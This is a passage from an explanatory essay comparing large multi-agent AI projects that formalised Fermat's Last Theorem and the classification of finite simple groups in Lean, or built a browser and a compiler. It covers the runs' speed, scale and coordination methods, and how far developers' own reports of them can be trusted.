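The platform had checked each statement separately, so Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one project. A separate program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run further tests before they trust AI-written Lean code, and links to a report of a bug in Lean's own checker.

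The proof is correct but hard to maintain. About two in five of its theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word, and a fifth of its lines are copies. This duplication arose because the agents worked in isolation, which saved them from having to coordinate. An update to Lean and its main library forced changes in 26% of the files.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a human project, funded from 2024 to 2029, to formalise the same theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says that the result teaches us nothing about mathematics but a lot about what formalisation can now do. The agents' 11 days and the project's five years are not comparable, because Buzzard's team reviews every change by hand, writes general results that other mathematicians can reuse, and does not aim for a full proof in this period. The agents proved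 only the special cases they needed, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

### Why the second Fermat run gives no multiplier

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with a much larger team. The table compares the two runs, using Martin's figures for the second:

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | One lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Roughly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early Claude Fable 5.2 |
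| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Starting material | The theorem, plus code from failed attempts and human projects | 60 statements, their definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a shared database |
| Guidance during the run | Occasional priorities from people | Automatic reminders of the time left |

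Eleven days is 264 hours, so the second team was about nine times as fast. The two teams did different jobs, however, so this ratio doesn't measure how much more productive the second team was. The first team had to find a way through the proof. The second received 59 milestones toward the theorem and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. Those lemmas are a tiny fraction of the 29,511 theorems, but a few hard lemmas can take longer to prove than thousands of easy ones. The second team also used a newer model and wrote a much shorter proof.

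The number of agents alone can't explain the speed either. If "dozens" means 50, the second team had 20 times as many agents as the first and spent 28,700 agent-hours on the proof, compared with 13,200. Each of its agents wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour, compared with about 450,000 in September. Many of the thousand may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean, the lead or another agent's result, though the newer model may also have written less between checks.

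Measuring the second team's multiplier would require giving one Fable 5.2 agent the same 60 statements and tools, and that agent might need years. Runs with 10 and 100 agents would be more practical and would show whether the last 900 agents made any difference. Under Amdahl's law, they would make little difference if the slowest part of the proof is a long chain of results, each of which depends on the one before.

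Anthropic tried teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In November each agent had its own small virtual machine. Cursor had a similar problem when hundreds of agents compiled code on one machine and the disk could not keep up. Adding an engineer to a human team seldom slows down everyone else's computer.

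### Axiom's 43 million lines

The mathematics company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days.

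People did more here than in either Fermat run. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them an initial plan of the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and divides the work into 100 milestones. The result is therefore the work of a mixed team, and it is unknown how much the agents could have done alone.

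The result is 43.1 million lines long, over three times as long as the first Fermat proof. The second Fermat team proved the same theorem as the first in a seventh of the lines, so the number of lines depends on how a team writes as much as on how much it proves. The greater length therefore doesn't mean this team was three times as productive.

Most of the problems in this project were in the original articles. Besides many minor slips, Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy problems, or about one in every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove another way. Many of the faults had got past authors, referees and decades of readers. The large human team had still produced a correct theorem, because people could repair or bypass the faults in its proof.

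### What the successful projects had in common

The successful teams had tasks that could be split into separate parts, a shared record of finished and remaining work, and a strict verifier. Each of these seems to matter, because some teams had two of them and still got stuck.

When Carlini's agents reached the Linux kernel, they still had a record of claimed tasks and a clear test, but the work no longer came in separate parts. Testing different files for each agent let them make progress again. The early Fermat teams had Lean and a theorem that was later divided into thousands of pieces, but they lacked a reliable record of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me. Their success doesn't isolate the effect of the record, because the platform also sped up Lean and made earlier results easier to find, and the agents could reuse code from the failed attempts.

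Cursor's browser had separate parts, and planners kept track of them. The agents could check their work against the Rust compiler, official web standards and reference images, but they had no test of whether the whole was a good browser. They wrote a million lines of code that mostly ran, but its basic design didn't suit the purpose. Anthropic's game-building swarms were a more extreme case, since their changes got into the program but nobody could enjoy the game.

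A hierarchy seems less essential. Cursor's agents did badly when they all had equal status, but Carlini's 16 agents managed without a hierarchy. Carlini's failing tests already provided a list of separate jobs, whereas Cursor's agents had to decide what a browser needed. The teams also used different models, which could explain some of the difference. In the second Fermat run, a newer model with a database did what had earlier required a purpose-built platform, though the list of 60 statements already provided part of the plan.

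### How far to trust these reports

Nearly all of these accounts come from the systems' developers, most of whom sell the models or tools involved. Anyone with a large enough computer can still run Lean on the published Fermat and classification proofs, and Carlini and Cursor have published their code. But outsiders can't check whether a team succeeded because of its planners, its tests, its model or the engineer who kept adjusting the instructions.

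Developers also choose which projects to write about. If a company tries ten large projects and describes only the two that worked, readers see a success rate of 100%. Lin is unusually candid in listing abandoned arrangements, but describes only failures that preceded an eventual success. Anthropic reports that "a number of" early Fermat attempts failed, but doesn't say how many.

None of the programming or proof projects had a single-agent control. One agent might have written a smaller and better browser in a few months, or the compiler for less than $20,000. Lin thought a single agent would be far too slow for a full browser, which is plausible but concerns only speed. The accounts also do not give error rates per step. They show that large teams of agents can finish some very large jobs, but not that their members make fewer mistakes or waste less work than one agent would.
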